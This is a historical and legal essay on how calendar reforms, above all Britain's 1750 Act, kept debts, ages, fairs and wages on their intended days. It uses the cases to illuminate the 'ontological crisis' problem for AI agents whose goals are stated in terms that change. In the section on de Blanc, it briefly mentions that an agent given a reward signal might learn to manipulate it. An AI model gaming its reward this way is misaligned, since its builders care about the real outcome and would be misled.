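# Keeping goals and obligations intact when a calendar, an age or a unit is redefined

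## Conventional quantities and the problem of goals that depend on them

Dates, legal ages, clock times, currencies and reference interest rates all depend on rules that people or institutions have adopted. Institutions sometimes change those rules while contracts, laws and plans still rely on them, so somebody must decide what the old commitments require. Lawmakers, judges and, more recently, programmers have made such decisions many times. Researchers who study artificial agents face a related problem, called the ontological-crisis problem, of how an agent should pursue a goal stated in terms that its new picture of the world no longer contains or uses differently.

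### A debt due on 29 September 1752

Suppose an English farmer borrows £100 at 5 per cent on 29 September 1750 and promises in writing to repay it on 29 September 1752. Parliament then passes an Act to correct the calendar. The Act skips the 3rd to the 13th of September 1752, so Thursday the 14th comes right after Wednesday the 2nd.

The farmer now has two possible due dates. The day called 29 September in the new calendar comes 16 days after 2 September. The day both parties had in mind when they signed comes 27 days after 2 September and is now called 10 October. Eleven days of interest on £100 is only about three shillings, but a farmer waiting to sell a harvest might care a good deal about the extra time.

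When the farmer signed, "the day called 29 September 1752" and "the day 731 days from now" were the same day, so neither party had any reason to say which description they meant. After the Act they were different days, and "pay on time" could mean either. For debts of this sort, Parliament chose the day 731 days after signing, now called 10 October, but the same Act kept most court sittings on their named dates.

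### Days and their names

To write such rules, the drafters needed separate terms for a day and its date. The *Calendar (New Style) Act 1750*, as printed in the Irish Statute Book, uses "natural day" for an actual day, whatever its date, and "nominal day" for the day that has a given date in the calendar in force. Parliament ordered that the natural day after 2 September should count as the 14th, "omitting for that time only the eleven intermediate nominal days", so the change skipped eleven dates without removing any natural days.

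Old Style dates follow the older Julian calendar, and New Style dates follow the Gregorian calendar, which Pope Gregory XIII introduced in 1582. The farmer's 29 September Old Style is 10 October New Style. The Julian calendar has a leap day every fourth year, which makes its average year 365.25 days. The year of the seasons is about eleven minutes shorter, so the spring equinox moves a day earlier in the calendar roughly every 128 years. According to the Act's preamble, the equinox fell around 21 March in 325, at the time of the Council of Nicaea, and on 9 or 10 March by 1750. The Gregorian calendar drops the leap day in century years that are not divisible by 400, so 1800 and 1900 were common years and 2000 was a leap year. This makes the average year 365.2425 days, and the remaining drift takes some three thousand years to reach a day.

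### What makes a quantity conventional

A conventional quantity is one whose value depends on a rule that people or institutions have adopted. The philosopher John Searle supplied the standard account of how such things can exist. In *Social Ontology*, Searle (2006) argues that physics and chemistry alone do not make a piece of paper a twenty-dollar bill; people also have to accept it as money. He calls facts of this type institutional and gives their general form as "X counts as Y in context C". He also offers a rough test for telling them from facts about mass or gravity, which is whether the fact could have existed if there had never been any conscious agents. Without such agents, the Earth would still have rotated, but no day would have been 29 September. The date is still objective in the everyday sense that a farmer who thinks it is the 28th when it is the 29th is mistaken.

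In the farmer's case, X is a natural day, Y is "29 September 1752", and C is Britain and its dominions once the new calendar is in force. The context matters because, for most of the two centuries before the reform, the same natural day had different dates in London and Paris. According to Tieffenbach's explanation of Searle's formula in *The Sounds of Institutional Facts*, the Y term refers to the same thing as the X term but gives it an institutional description.

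Searle's formula can be applied in layers, as it is in the case of the debt. A natural day counts as 29 September, 29 September counts as the due date under the bond, and letting the due date pass without paying counts as default. Parliament changed the bottom layer, and everything above it would have shifted too unless someone acted to prevent it. Searle also points out that the top layer sometimes has nothing physical underneath. In his parable, a village wall decays to a line of stones, which the villagers still treat as a boundary. Money can do without even the stones, since it needs only a record of numbers against people's names. A court puzzled by a date can always go back to the natural day, but a currency or a reference interest rate may have no comparable object behind it, which is a reason to expect those cases to be harder.

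"Conventional quantity" is a somewhat wider term than Searle's "institutional fact". Searle (2015), in *Status functions and institutional facts*, denies that driving on the right is an institution in the sense that property is, because it does not generate rights and obligations in the way that property does. A bare calendar date looks more like driving on the right, because nobody owes money merely because today is the 29th. The bond creates the obligation, and the date only determines when it is due. A legal age is different, since turning 21 could itself give a person new powers. This report counts both dates and legal ages as conventional quantities because an adopted rule fixes their values.

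The rule fixes a conventional quantity regardless of what people happen to be thinking. Tieffenbach imagines a football game in which everyone present has a moment of amnesia just as a player scores a touchdown, and argues, plausibly, that the team still gets its six points. By the same reasoning, a farmer who hadn't heard about the calendar reform would still have woken on the 14th.

### Three ways to upset a goal

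If a flood carries away the bridge to the lender's town, the world has changed, and the farmer needs a new route to the same end. If the farmer rereads the bond and finds that the date on it is 25 September, the world is the same, but the farmer's belief about it has become more accurate. If Parliament renames the days, an institution has changed what a word in the goal refers to.

These kinds of change can occur together. Passing an Act is an event in the world, and the farmer has to come to believe that it happened. But even a farmer who knows every word of the Act about the names of days, and the position of the sun as well, still has to ask which day the promise was about. Once the farmer knows everything about the flood or the misread bond, the only thing left to do is plan. One kind of change can also lead to another. The preamble describes the Julian calendar as "discovered to be erroneous",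 which is a change of belief about astronomy, but the discovery did not rename any days. Parliament had to do that, and it chose not to for well over a century after Gregory's reform.

Writers on artificial agents have paid little attention to the institutional case. The nearest treatment is a chapter on concepts whose content depends on how people define them at the time, in Pärnpuu's University of Tartu master's thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016). One example is a machine that looks after human health and uses a purely biological definition of a human being, in a future where people have brain chips and fully working artificial limbs. Pärnpuu points out that an agent can learn what a social term now covers by watching how people speak and behave, whereas it could not learn undiscovered physics that way. But current usage may be a bad guide. A machine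 built in a slave-holding society to follow the local use of "person" would act terribly despite having learned the word correctly.

### Fixed and updating reference

Whenever one text cites another, lawyers have to decide whether to follow current usage. A fixed reference keeps the meaning it had when the contract, law or goal was made, while an updating reference means whatever the responsible institution currently says it means. Suppose a farmer owes money on 29 September, and a calendar reform then renames that day 10 October. The money is due on 10 October if the reference is fixed, and on the new 29 September if it updates.

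Careful drafters say whether a reference to an outside document or number is fixed or follows later changes. Under the Government of Canada's *Incorporation by Reference in Regulations Act* (2015), a regulator may cite a document either as it stood on a stated date or "as it is amended from time to time". The regulator has the same choice when citing an "index, rate or number" published by an outside body such as the Bank of Canada. Because people have to be able to find out what the rule now is, the Act also bars convictions that depend on a cited document or rate to which the accused had no access. The Illinois General Assembly's *Section 230.50 Incorporation By Reference* (2025) excludes all later editions of the materials it cites. Under the New Mexico Statutes' *Section 12-2A-12* (2018), a statute by default picks up later amendments to another procedural statute that it cites, but not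 to a rule that it cites.

That last pattern makes sense given who would do the updating. In a report on the House of Commons of Canada's website, a parliamentary committee insisted on fixed text because a regulation that automatically follows an outside body's document lets that body change the law without review by Parliament or anyone to whom Parliament gave the power. Similarly, if an agent's goal contains an updating reference, whoever controls the definition can change part of the goal.

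The case for updating references rests mostly on the problems caused by leaving them fixed. The law professor Hartnett (2025), in *Repairing the Reference Canon*, describes how American federal courts once had to follow state procedure as it stood in 1789. By 1848 a federal court in New York was supposed to use the procedure of 1789 while the state's own courts used a new code. In 1872 Congress changed the rule so that federal courts followed state procedure as it changed. Hartnett argues that judges should now read references to federal statutes and court rules as references to the current version, with special treatment for provisions that the lawmaker has repealed or renumbered. He grants that fixed reading may once have suited judges, who had the Acts of Congress in order of date and no code that merged the amendments.

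When a statute refers to other law without saying whether later changes count, judges have disagreed about how to read it. In 1801 Congress gave a new court in the District of Columbia the powers "by law vested in the circuit courts". A year later it abolished the circuit courts it had in mind and restored older ones with narrower powers. In *Kendall v. United States* (1838) the Supreme Court held that the District's court kept the 1801 powers, reasoning that "no other rule would furnish any certainty as to what was the law". Chief Justice Taney dissented because he thought the statute obviously meant that the court's powers would grow and shrink with those of the other circuit courts. Both readings are reasonable and fit the statute's wording.

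Anyone who writes "as currently defined" into a law or a goal also needs to specify which date "currently" refers to, as *Brown v. United States* (2024) shows. A federal statute imposes a fifteen-year minimum sentence for illegally possessing a gun on people with three earlier convictions for serious drug offences, and it takes its definition of a drug from schedules that the Attorney General revises every year. The government argued for the schedules in force at the time of the earlier drug crime, one defendant for those in force at the time of the gun crime, and another for those in force at sentencing. The Court sided with the government by six votes to three.

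### The ontological-crisis problem

A similar gap between a goal and the terms used to state it can arise in artificial agents. An agent describes its surroundings in a world model, or ontology, which is a set of states or objects with rules for predicting what follows from what. Its goal is often a utility function, which assigns each state in the model a number for how desirable it is. An agent that learns may replace its model with a better one. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, pointed out that the original goal may then not be well defined, and called this an ontological crisis.

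De Blanc's example is an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers define temperature by the movement of atoms, so the agent can calculate the utility of any state from how the atoms in it move. The agent then adopts quantum physics. Its new model does not treat atoms as clearly defined objects and may not include them at all. The region's temperature has not changed, but the utility function needs an input that the new model does not supply. Human physicists carried the notion of temperature over into quantum theory, so a good translation exists, but the agent needs some way of finding it.

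One way to avoid the problem is to state the goal in terms of the agent's own sensations or a reward signal, since these stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about the room, and a reward signal is only a stand-in that the agent might learn to manipulate. He instead proposes translating the new model's states back into the old model's and applying the original utility function to those.

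The calendar reform produced a problem similar to the temperature one, and another that is harder to notice. Suppose a second bond was payable on 10 September 1752. The new calendar has no such date (the day itself became 21 September), so anyone who looks it up knows there is a question to answer. The farmer's 29 September does exist in the new calendar, but it falls eleven days early, and someone who looks it up sees no sign of the error. An agent that checks only whether its goal is still well defined would notice the problem with the second bond but miss the one with the farmer's.

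De Blanc ends the paper by remarking that humans go through ontological crises too, and suggests finding out how they re-interpret their values when this happens. The usual example, also given on the discussion forum LessWrong, is a believer's loss of faith. Pärnpuu imagines a devout woman who helps the poor because the Bible tells her to, stops believing, and goes on helping them out of ordinary decency. Such changes are hard to study because they are private and slow. As Pärnpuu notes, people also usually have several motives for what they do, so an outsider can hardly tell which one preserved the goal.

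Changes to conventional quantities are much easier to observe. They happen on known dates, anyone can work out both readings of an obligation to the day or the penny, and the people responsible often recorded which reading they chose and for which obligations. Studying these changes only partly answers de Blanc's request, which was for the cognitive methods that individuals use. A statute is the product of drafting and bargaining, and Parliament had the authority to decree which day a debt fell due, an authority no physicist has over what an agent's temperature goal should now mean. The calendar is also an unusually easy case, because every natural day under the old system still exists under the new one and has exactly one new name.

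## The British Calendar Act of 1750, provision by provision

Parliament kept some events on their named dates, so they came eleven days sooner, and kept others on their natural days, so only their dates changed. It gave Easter a rule of its own. Parliament could have applied either of the first two rules to all existing dates, because every natural day kept exactly one name. Poole (1995), in *Give us our eleven days!*, a history of the reform, calls the resulting calendar "half reformed".

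Lord Chesterfield, who admitted he was no astronomer, brought in the bill, and scientists including the Astronomer Royal helped to draft it. The Duke of Newcastle, one of the chief ministers, was reluctant to "stir matters that had long been quiet", according to History of Parliament's *‘Time, that great discoverer of truth and falsehood’* (2017). The bill received royal assent on 22 May 1751, according to The Spectator (1952). Lawyers still cite it as a 1750 Act because they date old Acts by the opening of the parliamentary session. This session opened in January, which still belonged to 1750 because the English legal year then began on 25 March. The Act also changed the start of the year to 1 January, beginning in 1752.

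### Dates kept and days kept

In the Irish Statute Book text, section 1 keeps courts and certain meetings on their nominal dates, which meant holding them "eleven days sooner" than before. It covers the law terms of St Hilary and St Michael, the quarter sessions, "all other courts, of what nature or kind soever", and every meeting at which a town or company elected its officers or swore them in. Section 3 applies the same rule to the fixed feasts and fasts of the Church.

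Sections 4, 5 and 6 make exceptions for events that kept their natural days, so events that had always shared a date could now fall on different dates. Suppose a town lit its Guy Fawkes bonfire and held a cattle fair on 5 November. From 1752 the town still lit the bonfire on 5 November, which would have been 25 October in the old calendar. The fair kept its natural day, 5 November in the old calendar, so its new date was 16 November.

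| Matter | Section | Rule | Effect after 2 September 1752 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilary and Michaelmas law terms, quarter sessions and most other courts | 1 | Nominal day | Same date, eleven days sooner |
| Elections, meetings and swearing-in of officers in towns and companies | 1 | Nominal day | Same date, eleven days sooner |
| Fixed feasts, fasts and days of thanksgiving | 3 | Nominal day | Same date, eleven days sooner |
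| Easter and the feasts that depend on it | 3 | New tables | Same day as under the old tables, or up to five weeks sooner |
| Law terms, meetings, markets and fairs set by Easter | 3 | New tables | Move with the new Easter |
| Markets and fairs on fixed dates, and the courts held with them | 4 | Natural day | Same day, date eleven days later |
| Court of Session and Court of Exchequer in Scotland; April meeting of the company that managed the Great Level of the Fens | 4 | Natural day | Same day, date eleven days later |
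| Opening and closing of common pasture on fixed dates | 5 | Natural day | Same day, date eleven days later |
| Rents, debts, annuities, deliveries, leases and apprenticeships agreed before 14 September 1752 | 6 | Natural day | Same day, new date |
| Coming of age, for people born before 14 September 1752 | 6 | Natural day | Same day, new date |
| Interest on money | 6 | Count of natural days | Payable only for days that actually passed |

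Some of these entries follow from others, but nobody could have worked out the whole table from a general principle. A court that sat at a fair to settle traders' disputes would have been useless eleven days before the traders came, so the drafters took such courts out of section 1 and put them with the fairs. Other entries look arbitrary. English courts kept their dates while the two Scottish courts kept their days, and the April meeting of the Fens company was the only corporate meeting to get an exemption. The Act gives no reason for either choice.

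### Reasons for the classes

The drafters' main concern was property. Poole points out that people in the eighteenth century understood the word broadly, to include rents, wages and bills, grazing rights, and an heir's right to inherit on coming of age. Bringing a rent day forward would take something from the tenant, who would have to find the same sum after eleven fewer days of farming. Section 5 covers a similar problem with common pasture. In many places a piece of land belonged to one person for part of the year, and other people had the right to graze animals on it for the rest. If the second period had begun eleven days sooner, the animals might have arrived before the crop was harvested. The drafters wrote only that the change "might be attended with many inconveniences".

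According to Poole, Isaac Newton drafted a calendar bill around 1699 that handled payments differently. Payments would fall on New Style dates, and the payer would deduct an amount for the missing days. For eleven days out of a year, the deduction comes to about seven pence in the pound, or 3 per cent. This would have protected the payer just as well and let everyone work from a single calendar. But a deduction only works for things that can be divided, such as rent. It can't be applied to the day on which someone turns twenty-one or a tenant must hand over the keys. Parliament's solution of keeping the natural day covered all of these in the same way.

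Poole gives two reasons why fairs kept their old place in the season. They counted as a kind of property, and they had to suit the seasons. The second reason comes from a 1753 pamphlet by William Parker, who was trying to persuade a doubtful reader to keep Christmas on the new date. Parker compared the reform to setting a slow clock forward, so he had to explain why fairs, unlike Christmas, had not moved eleven days earlier in the season. If they had, a wool fair might have come "before the sheep are fit to be sheared", and a fruit fair before the fruit was ripe. Parker wrote after the event and with a case to make, and section 4 itself gives no reason. But his argument is sound, because sheep and fruit would be ready eleven days later by the new calendar.

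The fairs and the contracts were also linked, because many farm labourers hired themselves out by the year at a fair. Section 4 mentions fairs "for the hiring of servants". Poole gives the example of a labourer hired at Michaelmas, 29 September, in 1751, who would get the last of the year's wages on 9 October 1752 and go to the hiring fair the next day, Old Michaelmas. If the fair had stayed on 29 September while the contract ran its full term, the labourer would still have been bound to the old master when it was held. Once Parliament had decided to protect yearly contracts, it more or less had to let the hiring fairs move to 10 October as well.

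The Act gives no reason for treating courts and corporations differently, but the preamble suggests one. It cites "frequent mistakes" in the dates of documents, and disputes arising from them, because England, Scotland and the rest of Europe counted differently. Two parties to a lease can ask each other which day they meant. A judge, a juror and a litigant can't settle a date among themselves in this way, and each would look up the next sitting in the new almanac. Moving a sitting by eleven days also does very little harm to people with a year's notice. This explains why a public body needs one well-known date, but not why that date had to keep its old name. The Scottish courts, for example, could announce new dates and sit on their old natural days.

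### Section 6

Sections 1, 3, 4 and 5 concern events that recur every year, and they have no end date. Section 6 instead covers obligations and people partway through a term when the calendar changed. It applies to any lease, bond, note or other agreement already in existence or made before 14 September 1752, the first day of the new dating. It also applies to payments under custom or Acts of Parliament passed before that day, and to the ages of people born before it.

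The drafters used a fixed cut-off rather than a test of whether the parties had expected the reform. This is easy to apply but sometimes gives an odd result. Suppose two merchants who know about the Act sign a note on 1 August 1752, payable on 29 September, and mean the date in the new calendar. Under the wording of section 6, the money is due on 10 October because they signed before the cut-off. A note with the same wording signed on 14 September is due on 29 September in the new calendar, because by then that date has only one meaning.

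The first half of the section forbids any reading of the Act that would "accelerate or anticipate" a payment, a delivery, the end of a lease or a coming of age, because dropping dates can only make these come too soon. The ban alone doesn't set a date for them, so the second half requires each to happen on the natural day on which it would have happened "in case this Act had not been made".

This is a counterfactual test, and it is unusually easy to apply because the old Julian calendar is a short list of rules that anyone can keep using after it has lost its legal force. The person applying the test finds the natural day on which the date in the agreement would have fallen under the old calendar, then looks up that day's date in the new one. They don't have to imagine how British history would have gone without the reform, or what the parties would have said if asked.

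For most debts, the due date moves by eleven days, and sections 4 and 5 state that number. Section 6 doesn't, so it also covers cases where eleven is wrong. A bond signed in June 1750, for example, might be payable on 10 February 1751. Lawyers began the year on 25 March, so that February came near the end of 1751, twenty months after signing. The Act then ended the legal year 1751 on 31 December, so no day in English law was ever 10 February 1751, and the day in question became 10 February 1752. Somebody who assumed that the year had always begun in January would have called for the money a year early. The counterfactual test gives the right day without adding eleven days, because that day falls before September 1752.

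The eleven-day correction is wrong again from March 1800, when the two calendars become twelve days apart because section 2 removes that year's leap day. A lease made in 1750 to end on 29 September 1849 would end on 11 October by the counterfactual test, but always adding eleven days would give 10 October. For fairs, section 4 becomes inconsistent, since it requires the natural day on which the fair would have fallen without the Act and then explains this as eleven days later. Parker's harvest argument favours eleven days, because a fair held every 10 October stays at the same point in the seasons, while one that follows the Julian calendar slowly slips later.

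#### Coming of age

Suppose someone was born on 10 September 1731. The twenty-first birthday should be 10 September 1752, but no such date occurred. Under section 6 the question is which natural day would have had that date. The day after 2 September would have been the 3rd and was instead the 14th, so the day that would have been the 10th was the 21st. The heir comes of age on 21 September 1752. (Strictly, the common law treated a person as of age from the day before the birthday, which would make it the 20th. The correction for the calendar is eleven days either way.)

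Someone born on 20 September 1731 still had a birthday on 20 September 1752, but by the old calendar's count was then eleven days short of twenty-one years. Section 6 requires "the full number of years and days", so that person reached twenty-one on 1 October. This rule prevented young people from inheriting or finishing an apprenticeship eleven days early at the expense of their guardians or masters.

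The rule also preserves the age gap between people born on either side of the change. A child born on 2 September 1752 is one day older than a child born the next day, which was 14 September. If both came of age on the named anniversary, the elder would do so on 2 September 1773 and the younger twelve days later. Under section 6, the elder comes of age on 13 September 1773 and the younger, who was born under the new calendar and needs no correction, on the 14th.

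#### Interest

Section 6 makes interest payable only for "the true number of natural days" that the money remains unpaid. A one-year loan of £1,000 at 5 per cent, made on 29 September 1751, falls due on 10 October 1752, as any other debt would. If the borrower repays on the new 29 September and the lender accepts, interest is payable for 11 fewer days.

From 29 September 1751 to 2 September 1752 is 339 days, because 1752 was a leap year. One more day leads to the 14th and another fifteen to the 29th, which makes 355. The interest is

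£1,000 × 0.05 × 355/365 = £48.63,

and not the £50 that the dates on the paper would suggest. The Act settles how many days to count but not what to divide by. A lender who divided by the 366 days of an ordinary leap year would get £48.50.

The £1.37 also mattered because English law at the time capped interest at 5 per cent a year, and £50 for 355 days works out at about 5.14 per cent. A lender who innocently charged a full year's interest between the two Septembers would have exceeded the legal limit. It is hard to know whether the drafters had this in mind, but their rule prevents it. The rule also brings back Newton's idea where it works best, since the sum has to change if the payment date stays the same.

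Section 6 covers a closed group of people and agreements, so parts of it eventually ceased to apply. Everyone born before 14 September 1752 had died by the later nineteenth century. The text now in force in Britain no longer includes the words on coming of age, apprenticeship, annuities and the delivery of goods, but it still has the rules on rents, leases and natural days of interest. Fairs, by contrast, can continue indefinitely. Section 4 as it stood in 1991 no longer mentioned the Scottish courts but still had the rule for markets and fairs.

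### Easter

Easter never had a fixed date, so neither of the two main rules could deal with it. Section 3 recites the old rule from the Book of Common Prayer, which put Easter on the first Sunday after the first full moon after 21 March. The Church took the date of the full moon from a table rather than from observation, and the table relied on "golden numbers", which give a year's place in a nineteen-year cycle. After nineteen years the moon's phases return to almost the same dates in the Julian calendar. The small discrepancy adds up to a day in about three centuries, and by 1750 the table was, in the words of section 3, "considerably erroneous".

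Parliament replaced the table with new ones that would agree "as nearly as may be" with the decree of the Council of Nicaea. This kept the purpose of the old rule but changed the method of calculation, which no longer served that purpose. The new tables also have a built-in update. One reproduced in Andrews University's *A Table to Find Easter-Day* includes an instruction to move the golden numbers to different days in 1900, so that the Church's full moons stay close to the real ones.

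Politics also affected the design. According to Poole, the drafters wrote a separate British procedure that always gives the same Easter date as the Pope's, and presented it to the Archbishop of Canterbury as a technical correction to the familiar golden numbers.

The gap between the old and new Easters varies from year to year. In 1753 and 1754 they fall on the same Sunday. In 1755 the new tables put Easter on 30 March, while the old ones would have put it on 4 May in the new calendar. Adding a fixed number of days therefore can't convert one date into the other. Anyone who wanted to keep an Easter obligation on its old natural day would have had to go on using the old tables, which section 3 ordered printers to leave out of all future Prayer Books.

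### Gaps and repairs

The Act had several gaps, and Parliament found some of them before the calendar changed. An amending bill reached the Lords on 11 March 1752, according to British History Online's *House of Lords Journal Volume 27*, almost six months before the dates the Act removed.

The most obvious gap in Section 1 was that it required towns to keep nominal days even when those days did not exist in 1752. Some town charters required the election of officers on, say, 8 September, which was one of the missing dates. The amending Act records doubts about whether a town could hold its election at all that year. Parliament later repealed the clause that settled the matter, but Maryland State Archives' *Alexander's British statutes in force in Maryland* (1912) still prints it. For 1752 only, towns were to act on the natural day they would have used without the reform, so an election due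 on 8 September took place on the 19th. The clause also declared anything done on those days as valid as if the towns had done it on the missing dates. Payments and birthdays never had this problem because they followed natural days, which exist even when a named date is skipped.

The original Act also left doubt about the many rents and grazing rights that depended on Easter. Section 3 had dealt with courts, meetings, markets and fairs whose dates depended on Easter, but Section 6 appeared to hold the rents and grazing rights to the old natural day, even though Easter itself had moved. The amending Act, printed in the Irish Statute Book's *Calendar Act 1751*, ties them all to the new Easter. Poole says this change concerned fairs linked to Easter, but the original Act had already moved those fairs, and the new clause covers pasture, rents and "other payments".

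The clause departs from the principle that nobody should have to pay early. A tenant whose rent fell due on Easter Monday had to pay on 31 March in 1755, five weeks earlier than under the old tables. Parliament added only that nobody's title to land would change, apart from the timing. It most likely chose this rule because following the old Easter would have been too much trouble. Few tenants could compute a full moon from a discarded table, though any of them could add eleven days to a date, and landlord and tenant would have had to keep track of two Easters a year.

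The Lord Mayor of London's difficulty came from two Acts that each made sense separately. By custom the new mayor took the oath at the Guildhall on 28 October and went to the Court of Exchequer at Westminster on the 29th. The calendar Act kept the first ceremony on 28 October, but another Act of the same session, which shortened the Michaelmas law term, moved the second to 9 November. This left eleven days between the two ceremonies. The amending Act moved the oath to 8 November, which was 28 October by the old calendar, so both ceremonies returned to their old natural days. The start of the law term also returned almost to its old natural day, because the shortening Act delayed it by ten days, which almost cancelled the effect of section 1.

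Chester had a similar problem. Its mayoral ceremony took place on the Friday after St Denis's Day, 9 October, alongside a fair. Under the 1750 Act, the ceremony kept its date but the fair kept its day, which separated them by a week or two. According to Poole, Parliament hurriedly attached the remedy to a 1753 Act about diseased cattle. The problem arose in both cities because the 1750 Act was drafted to sort events one at a time by type and, apart from the courts held with fairs, made little provision for events that people needed to hold together.

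The last correction, an Act passed in 1753, dealt with herring fishing. The newly founded British fishing association had found that its boats now had to put out and return eleven natural days earlier than intended, while foreign boats, which Parliament could not command, stayed for the end of the season, when the catch was better. The herring season depended on nature at least as much as a wool fair did, but nobody had thought to list it among the exceptions, so its dates moved with those of the courts and the feast days. Poole notes that the 1753 clause required only that the fisheries follow "the calendar now in use", which leaves it unclear whether British boats were to go back to their old days or foreign boats were supposed to leave early as well.

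## Other reforms of dates and ages, from 1582 to 2023

Parliament had more than fifteen months between royal assent and the missing dates, and it used some of that time to amend the Act. Other governments that redefined dates or ages mostly allowed less time and wrote shorter rules, and they made different choices about who should gain or lose.

| Reform | Change | Notice | Existing debts and deadlines | Pay |
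|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papal bull, 1582 | 15 October follows 4 October | About seven months | Judges add ten days to yearly and monthly payments | No separate rule |
| Japan, 1873 | 1 January follows the 2nd day of the twelfth month | 23 days | No rule in the edict | Nothing for the last two days of the old year |
| Russia, 1918 | 14 February follows 31 January | One week | Same natural day at first, same date from 1 July | One month's pay cut by 13/30 |
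| Samoa, 2011 | 31 December follows 29 December | Six months | Next day or next business day | Full pay for the missing day |
| South Korea, 2023 | Age runs from the date of birth by default | Six months | Ministry reads ages in contracts the same way | No rule |

### Ten days in 1582

Pope Gregory XIII's bull *Inter gravissimas*, dated 24 February 1582, put 15 October directly after 4 October. Gregory listed new dates for the saints' days that fell in the gap. In a single sentence on payments, he instructed judges who heard disputes to add ten days to the end of each yearly or monthly payment period, so that nobody would lose by the change.

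A tenant who paid rent every 11 November would therefore pay next on 21 November 1582, which is 365 days after the previous payment. Section 6 of the British Act has the same result for such payments. But Gregory addressed his instruction to judges, so a tenant whose landlord demanded the money on the 11th might have had to go to court to get the extra ten days.

His sentence doesn't mention interest, legal ages or a single debt due on a stated day. A judge could easily have extended it to such a debt, but only by analogy.

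Gregory depended on secular rulers to put the change into effect outside his own territories. Henry III of France missed the October change and dropped 10 to 19 December instead. He chose those dates partly because a gap in mid-November would have removed 11 November, when rents fell due and some contracts ended. He also wanted the change made in time for Paris to keep Christmas on the same day as Rome.

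Choosing the skipped days carefully leaves fewer events without a date, but a rent due the following spring still comes ten days early if everyone goes by the date. France relied on its courts for such cases, and the Parlement of Paris, the most important of them, insisted that the reform must not shorten the terms of contracts.

### Thirteen days in 1918

By 1918 the Julian and Gregorian calendars were thirteen days apart. The new Soviet government closed the gap with the Council of People's Commissars' *Introduction of a New Calendar* (1918), a decree of ten short articles signed by Lenin. The decree is dated 6 February in the New Style, when it was still 24 January in Russia, a week before the change.

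The Council divided existing debts into three groups by their due date under the old calendar. Debts due in the first two weeks of February had their dates moved thirteen days later, so they still fell due on the same actual day. Debts due from 1 July onwards kept their dates, so they fell due thirteen days sooner. For debts due between those periods, the date moved thirteen days later if both sides agreed. The decree has no rule for cases where they didn't, but the most likely reading is that the debt kept its date, like those due from July.

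On that reading, the decree could reverse the order in which two debts fell due. Suppose a customer owed a shopkeeper 100 roubles on 10 February, and the shopkeeper owed a supplier the same sum on 16 February. The first debt moved to 23 February, but the second stayed on 16 February unless the supplier agreed to wait. The shopkeeper, who had expected the money six days before having to pay the supplier, now had to pay a week before receiving it. Neither of the simpler rules, keeping every date or keeping every natural day, can reverse the order of debts.

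The Council gained a quick end to the old calendar, though Russian debtors lost thirteen days as a result. Until 1 July, people had to write the old date in brackets after the new one. From that day they could drop the brackets and read any old contract by the new calendar, without checking when the parties had signed it. British lawyers had no such date, because a lease signed before September 1752 might run for decades.

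They got some of it back through interest. At the first interest payment after the change, the Council told lenders and banks to leave thirteen days out of the count. Take a loan of 1,000 roubles at 5 per cent, with interest last paid on 1 January and next due on 1 July. The dates are 181 days apart, but only 168 days actually passed, so the interest is

1,000 × 0.05 × 168/365 = 23.01 roubles

and not 24.79. This is close to the deduction that Newton had proposed for England. The Council ordered no similar deduction for rent, however. A tenant who paid by the half-year on 1 July owed the full sum for thirteen fewer days.

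#### Wages and pensions

For wages, the Council also kept the payday and changed the amount. Employees who were paid at the end of the month were to receive on 28 February "their monthly pay minus thirteen thirtieths of it". Someone on 300 roubles a month would get

300 × 17/30 = 170 roubles.

The fraction treats February as if it had 30 days, with 17 remaining. It had 28, and only 15 remained from the 14th onward. A strictly proportional share would be 300 × 15/28, or 160.71 roubles, so this employee received about 9 roubles more.

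Employees paid on the 20th of each month got the same fraction, but eighteen days had passed between their paydays on 20 January (old calendar) and 20 February (new calendar). Eighteen days out of the usual thirty-one would have earned them 174.19 roubles, so they lost about 4 roubles. A single fraction was easier for paymasters than a separate calculation for each payday, and the errors were small. Workers who had to pay a full month's rent from little more than half a month's pay probably faced a more serious problem.

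Pensioners, by contrast, still received their full payments, but thirteen days later by the new calendar, which was the same day they would have been paid without the reform. Wage earners had the amount changed instead of the date, so both groups received money at much the same daily rate as before. The article on pensions has no end date, so someone used to being paid on the 1st would apparently have gone on being paid on the 14th long after everybody else had stopped converting dates.

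The decree has no article on legal ages. Anyone born before the change would reach a given birthday thirteen days sooner under the new calendar than under the old one, and the Council left others to decide whether that mattered.

### Japan's two-day month

All the conversions so far add or subtract a fixed number of days, at least until the next disputed leap year. Japan could not do this because its old calendar was lunisolar. The months followed the moon, and an occasional extra month kept the year in step with the sun. Each month had 29 or 30 days, and the order of long and short months changed from year to year. According to the National Diet Library's *Calendar History 2*, merchants had to learn the order each year because they collected and paid debts at the end of the month.

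Twelve months of this kind make a year of about 354 days. A date in the old calendar therefore moves earlier in the solar year by roughly a day a month, until a leap month moves it later by 29 or 30 days. When Japan changed calendars, the third day of the twelfth month became 1 January, a gap of about four weeks. For a debt due later in 1873, the gap would have depended on the month, and it would have been much larger after the leap month that the old calendar would have added that year.

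The counterfactual test in section 6 of the British Act still works here in principle, but it is harder to apply. An English tenant could apply it by adding eleven days, while a Japanese borrower would have needed someone to keep calculating the old calendar from the positions of the sun and moon, and to publish it.

The emperor's edict, quoted in Neojaponisme's *The solar calendar, the two Ms and Fukuzawa Yukichi*, came out on the ninth day of the eleventh month. It set the length of the year, the leap years and the hours of the day, but gave no rule for existing debts. The twelfth month now had only two days, so a debt due at the end of it might be owed on the second day or about four weeks later, on the day both sides had in mind. The National Diet Library describes "a great amount of confusion", which may well have included cases like this.

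Japan adopted the Gregorian date in 1873, but the edict set leap years by the Julian rule. Japan's calendar would have drifted a day from the Gregorian in 1900 if the government had not corrected the rule in 1898.

#### Did the government do it to save on salaries?

Government employees drew monthly salaries. According to Neojaponisme, the old calendar would have given them a payment for the twelfth month of 1872 and thirteen payments the following year, because that year had a leap month. Under the new calendar, they received nothing for the twelfth month, which was cut to two days, and twelve payments in 1873. By Neojaponisme's count, the government saved one month's pay in each year and got two days of unpaid work.

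That is right for a budget drawn up by named years, but it exaggerates what the employees lost. Most of the abolished twelfth month became part of January, and the government paid for January. Officials worked without pay only on the last two days of the old year.

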